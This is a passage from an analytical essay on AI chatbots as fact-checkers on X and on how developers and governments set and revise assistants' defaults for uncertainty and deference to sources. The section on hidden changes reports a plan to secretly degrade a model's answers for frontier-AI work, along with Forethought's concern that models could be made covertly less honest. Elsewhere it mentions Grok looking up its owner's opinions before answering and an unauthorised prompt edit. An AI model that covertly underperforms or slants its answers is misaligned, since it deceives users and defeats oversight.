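On these posts, human notes did twice as well as human notes in general, so R Street's comparison probably depends heavily on which posts the AI accounts could choose. Li and Bakker's raw figures are biased toward human notes. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and had more time to collect ratings, and X's scoring system penalizes notes with few ratings.

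Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings, scored 0 for "not helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 1 for "helpful". AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker present this as an advantage across the political spectrum, though it was very small on the right. When they used only raters who had judged every note on a post, AI notes again scored somewhat higher for helpfulness but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display.

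Raters also tended to see the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. The advantage was larger on health and medicine than on most subjects, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. The AI writer seems to have done best where established authorities had already published something it could cite.

All the AI notes that R Street studied included a link, compared with 87.8% of human notes. The AI notes often cited Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Grok named or linked to a source in fewer than a third of its replies on the same platform. Community Notes asks writers for sources and lets raters reject poor notes, while Grok's replies reach users without that review. This suggests that an institution's rules can matter more than an assistant's default behavior, at least when people check the results.

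Community Notes can't replace Grok for confirming true posts, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. In Wack and Warren's data, volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts, and X displayed none of them. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true about half the time. Professional fact-checkers also rarely publish confirmations, so someone who doubts a true claim may have no other way to get a quick answer on X.

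### Which bot each party prefers

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users were more likely to be Democrats. Both bots were available on X, so the makeup of X's audience can't explain the difference by itself.

Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, so Republicans who preferred Grok were generally not choosing a bot whose verdicts favored their party. Users from both parties also asked about Republicans' posts more often.

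Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact checks from the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Grok's answers on X always carry its name, so a correct verdict may persuade fewer people there than the same words would without the name.

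Attitudes to AI in general may differ by party too. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which AI fact checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to AI and human fact checks. Both experiments predate Grok, and Republicans' later preference for it suggests that which bot does the checking can matter more than whether the fact-checker is a machine.

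### A shared habit or rival machines?

This evidence could mean that people of every political view are getting used to asking chatbots to check facts. It could also mean that each side is choosing its own chatbot, which would prevent a common norm.

The phrase "@grok is this true?" supports the first reading because, unlike a private search, it challenges the poster in public. Some users tag Grok only to mock someone, and like "citation needed", the taunt works only if onlookers recognize the demand behind it. In Wack and Warren's data, Claude classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, although Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous.

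Using a bot may also make disagreement less unpleasant. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected misinformation. Personal attacks followed 72% of the corrections that people made themselves and none of those made through Grok. The study is small, but a person who expects insults for correcting a stranger has a good reason to let Grok do it. However, Bobek and colleagues suggest that people may look worse to others if they rely on AI in public.

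The second reading is well supported on which bots people trust, but less so on what the bots tell them. Both bots judged Republican-leaning accounts more harshly, and they flatly contradicted each other in only a minority of cases. If their verdicts became more alike, the two parties could prefer different bots and still get the same answer to most factual questions. The split could also widen, since xAI can change Grok's instructions at any time.

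Both readings can be true. Two people may agree that arguments should be settled by asking a chatbot but disagree about which chatbot to trust or what evidence could overrule it. They would then have no agreed way to settle a dispute if the chatbots gave different answers. The evidence that people agree on asking a chatbot is fairly strong on X, but X is one platform with a built-in bot, and people elsewhere may behave differently.

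Wack and Warren did not observe whether people accepted Grok's answers. To find out, researchers could follow threads after Grok contradicted a post and record whether the poster deleted it, gave evidence against Grok's answer or asked another chatbot. They could also record whether other users criticized posters who ignored the answer, as they would if accepting Grok's verdicts were a norm.

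## How developers and governments have set and changed the defaults

xAI can change how Grok treats the news media by editing a sentence in its instructions, and in July 2025 it did so several times in about a week. Other developers have changed their assistants' defaults quickly too. In two well-known cases an old default came back, once because users missed a model's manner and once because a chatbot had praised Hitler. Neither dispute was mainly about how the assistant handled evidence. Governments have moved more slowly, but their contracts could hold a default in place for longer than a developer's own rules do.

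### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty and contested questions

In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, whose defaults included "Express uncertainty", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By October 2025, OpenAI had loosened the third. If a user wrote that taxes are bad and challenged the assistant to change their mind, the assistant now had to argue for taxes, and OpenAI (2025) gave "I'm not here to convince you!" as an example of a wrong answer.

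Under the October 2025 version, an assistant answering a factual question should use reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where views differ, it should describe the significant ones, with citations when appropriate, and give each space according to how widely people accept it and how good its evidence is. This is close to Wikipedia's neutrality rule and has a similar ambiguity, because many people can accept a view that rests on weak evidence.

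The assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would change what the user does or should do, and be more explicit about it when a mistake could have serious consequences. By default, it should use everyday phrases instead of percentages. Such phrases make its calibration hard to check, since "I think" could mean 60% sure or 90% sure.

On medical and financial questions, the assistant should give information along with a short suggestion to see a professional. Neither a bare "talk to your doctor" nor a flat diagnosis would be enough. This rule is firmer than the one on uncertainty because a developer can switch it off but a user can't.

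OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle how often an assistant should hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Here are two invented sets of scores that both follow it:

| | Confident, right | Hedged, right | No answer | Hedged, wrong | Confident, wrong |
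|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set A** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| **Set B** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's answer is right. In both sets, a hedged answer scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so it beats no answer when *p* is above 50%. In set A, a confident answer scores 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4, which beats hedging only when *p* is above 75%. The assistant should therefore hedge when it is between 50% and 75% sure. In set B, a confident answer scores 4*p* − 2, twice as much as a hedged one, so hedging is never the best choice. OpenAI could therefore remove nearly every hedge from its models by switching from set A to set B, while keeping the wording of this rule the same.

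OpenAI has changed how its models hedge without announcing a change to its Model Spec. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which it said reflected user feedback. Its release notes list no revision of the Model Spec between December 2025 and August 2026. The update was meant to cut both needless doubt and needless certainty, so it may not have made answers on disputed facts more confident overall.

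OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules and that the model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In the 2025 version, an assistant pressed by a user to pick a side flipped an imaginary coin. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

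That was at least the fifth revision in 14 months, so OpenAI evidently has little trouble editing the document. Some edits remove the kind of outdated guidance that worries people who study entrenchment. In August 2026, for instance, the company deleted guidance for models that could not yet reason at length before answering.

Getting models to follow the spec is harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the spec in 72% of its tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests cover the whole spec, including tone and personality, so these figures don't measure how well any model follows the rule on uncertainty.

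### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, was a list of short principles for choosing between two answers. One favored the answer that gave less of an impression of medical authority. The January 2026 version is a long essay about character and judgment, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude.

In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists "calibrated" among the parts of honesty the constitution describes. Under the constitution, Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even where that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. On paper, this rules out treating the World Health Organization's statement on alcohol as final. Claude should also give balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and speak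 plainly where the evidence is clear. Deciding which kind of question someone has asked is hard, and two models following the same text could classify the same question differently.

Little besides Anthropic's own judgment keeps these rules in place. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that the constitution doesn't name anyone who has to approve changes. He also thinks it is far too early to make the document difficult to amend, since it is at best a second draft on extremely hard questions. He is probably right, but the same freedom would let Anthropic drop the passage on official bodies as easily as improve it.

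### Grok and the news media

xAI's edits to Grok's instructions are the clearest case of a developer changing source deference on purpose. Fortune (2025) describes the first two versions below, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* covers most of the later events, and the July 13 wording comes from an unofficial copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025).

| 2025 | What xAI did |
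|---|---|
| **May** | Told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media |
| **July 7** | Told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them |
| **Soon after** | Apologized and temporarily withdrew the instructions after Grok praised Hitler |
| **July 11** | Told it not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" |
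| **July 13** | Told it to assume bias in viewpoints from both the media and X users, and to look for sources representing all parties |
| **July 15** | Restored an earlier version that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers |

xAI gives different Grok products different instructions, so these may not all be steps in one sequence. Still, the answers changed within days. On July 8 Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by July 11 it said that scientifically there were only two. Nobody had to retrain the model.

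The public outcry was about antisemitism, and Grok's instructions to distrust the media outlasted it, with similar wording back by July 11. The instructions may have affected Grok's fact checks less than its opinions. In data Renault and colleagues collected from February to September 2025, Grok was still more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Most of that period fell outside these two weeks, so a month-by-month comparison would be a better test.

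Grok also deferred to a source in a way its instructions did not mention. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own and searched for what the company or Musk had said. In response, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis. Such an instruction has to stay in place for as long as the model keeps the habit it counteracts.

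Defaults that can be changed quickly are also fragile. In May 2025, one employee changed Grok's default for all its users by adding a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to its instructions without the company's approval. Grok then repeated the idea in public.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. The protesters mostly missed GPT-4o's warm manner, and some had come to think of it as a friend. Few defended the way it cited sources or expressed doubt.

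OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after bringing it back. When it announced the decision on January 29, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because only paying subscribers had the option and most ChatGPT users did not pay. Developers could still use the model through the API for the time being.

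Habituation delayed this change but did not prevent it. GPT-4o's users were unusually likely to resist, because they could name what they had lost and organize around it. A missing "as of last year" in an answer is much harder to notice. Users are therefore unlikely to defend a default for handling evidence, good or bad, as strongly as they defended a friendly voice.

### Government rules on truth and uncertainty

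On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." A second principle, neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

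Read literally, the order's first principle would require an assistant to express uncertainty about whether wine is good for the heart, rather than answer with a flat yes or no. But the principle doesn't settle which information is reliable. The order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, so the government has begun to define the neutrality it demands.

The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must obtain documents such as a model's usage policy and a summary of how it works, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. None of these requirements measures whether a model's hedges match its accuracy, so a developer could supply every document and still sell a badly calibrated assistant.

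The political pressure may have reached assistants that the public uses. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic was highlighting Claude's political neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats the training behind this neutrality as an adjustment to political demands. Anthropic says instead that it wants people across the political spectrum to consider Claude fair. Both motives could be real, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

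Anthropic also released its even-handedness test for other developers to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. These scores are close, so the leading models seem to have similar defaults on this measure. However, a high score doesn't always indicate accuracy, because a model can treat two political positions equally even when the evidence favors one.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but it has no general rule on when an assistant should hedge or which sources it should trust. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and require providers to improve the accuracy of answers. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions in one test set and no more than 5% of those in another. Every new model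 that has to pass such a test will have much the same pattern of refusals as the last one, so the test carries a default from model to model more dependably than anything in a developer's training data.

### How a purchase can fix or break a default

A purchasing rule can change a default that no developer wants to abandon first. Suppose users prefer confident answers, so the first company to make its assistant hedge more would lose customers. If a large buyer requires every bidder's assistant to acknowledge when evidence is mixed, no bidder loses that buyer's business by complying.

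The same rule can later make a default hard to change. An agency may build forms, staff training and acceptance tests around the answers it first approved, and a developer that improves those answers may have to go through approval again. Under the 2025 order, a vendor whose contract ends because it broke the principles may also have to pay for removing its system. That gives vendors a reason to choose wording that officials have already accepted. For example, a cautious vendor might keep citing the current federal guidance on alcohol even after better studies appear.

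How far the effect spreads depends on how the vendor complies. Retraining a model for the government would probably change it for everyone, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Adding a system message for government users costs almost nothing and doesn't change the public's default. Vendors seem more likely to use a system message to change wording and retraining to change deeper habits, such as deference to sources.

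Buyers' objections to an assistant's behavior don't always last. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that a planned partnership between xAI and the US government fell apart after Grok's antisemitic posts. But in September 2025 the government agreed to make Grok available to federal agencies.

### Preparing for changes

Forethought expects defaults to persist, so it recommends that developers prepare in advance to change important ones. A company could write an alternative spec, consult the people who would have to approve it, and build the training data and tests for the new behavior. It could then try the behavior on a small internal model or in a limited public release. Forethought's main example is making models less deferential to human correction, which it admits is disputed.

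The method would suit source deference well. A developer could prepare a version of its assistant that weighs the studies on a medical question instead of repeating official guidance, and release it once tests showed that it weighed them reliably. A trial release would also let users try the alternative, which mattered a great deal in the experiment with Bing. The danger is that a company with a replacement ready can also make a bad change quickly. xAI had problems in July 2025 even though it was able to make changes quickly.

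Forethought's second recommendation is to watch for "wet cement" moments, when a new ability or feature has no settled default and the first choice may set a precedent. One of its examples is an assistant that can see the user's room through a camera and infer things the user never told it. Such an assistant might also overhear two people arguing about a fact. It could correct one of them, offer to check, or stay silent. The default in the first popular product of this kind could shape what people consider normal.

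Another approach is to choose behavior that will still be good when models are much more capable. Forethought suggests honesty and impartiality but thinks few behaviors qualify. Calibration seems to qualify too, because a calibrated assistant hedges less as it becomes more accurate.

### Changes that users can't see

A published spec is of limited use if a company can alter answers after training without telling anyone. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how this nearly happened with Claude Fable. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card, the technical report accompanying the model's release, that it would secretly weaken Fable's answers if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. Claude's constitution commits the model to being open about any way it is holding back. After a public outcry, Anthropic switched to sending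 such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user.

The case shows that companies have the means to hide such policies, but it isn't evidence that they are doing so, because Anthropic had announced this one. Forethought points out that a company could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or only for one political group, and that outsiders would struggle to find out. An audit that used ordinary accounts could miss the change.

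Forethought wants companies to pledge not to make such hidden changes and to disclose the open ones prominently. It also proposes "system specs", which would cover the whole product, not just the model's training. Employees would then have a clear promise to hold their company to. Forethought concedes that the pledges offer rather weak protection until outsiders can verify them.

Businesses that build on a model can also change its defaults. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 spec, a developer instructs the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI generally allows this, although it sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT itself. A system spec from OpenAI alone would not show what each business had added.

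### The case against a common standard

A single standard for all assistants could be one way to address hidden changes and conflicting verdicts. OpenAI explains in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it has put its spec in the public domain, so any developer may copy it. So far, the leading developers have not adopted a common text. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown.

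Variety among assistants protects people against shared error. Suppose three assistants are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of questions, so someone who compares them will almost always see at least one right answer. If a rule makes all three follow an agency that is wrong on 10% of questions, they will all make the same mistakes, and comparing them won't reveal the errors. In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, dividing users among assistants that learned separately could also keep the feedback loop below the threshold for lock-in.

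Real assistants fall somewhere between these cases. They learn from much of the same text, and in Full Fact's trial three models made the same mistake about a broken aircraft window. Most people consult only one assistant, so they miss disagreements that could reveal an error. Variety among assistants also makes it harder for two people who trust different ones to settle a dispute.

A disclosure standard would keep most of the benefit of variety. Regulators or buyers could require an assistant to name its sources, date its information and say when a business has changed its instructions on a contested subject, without dictating which sources to use. Two people with conflicting answers could then at least compare these disclosures.
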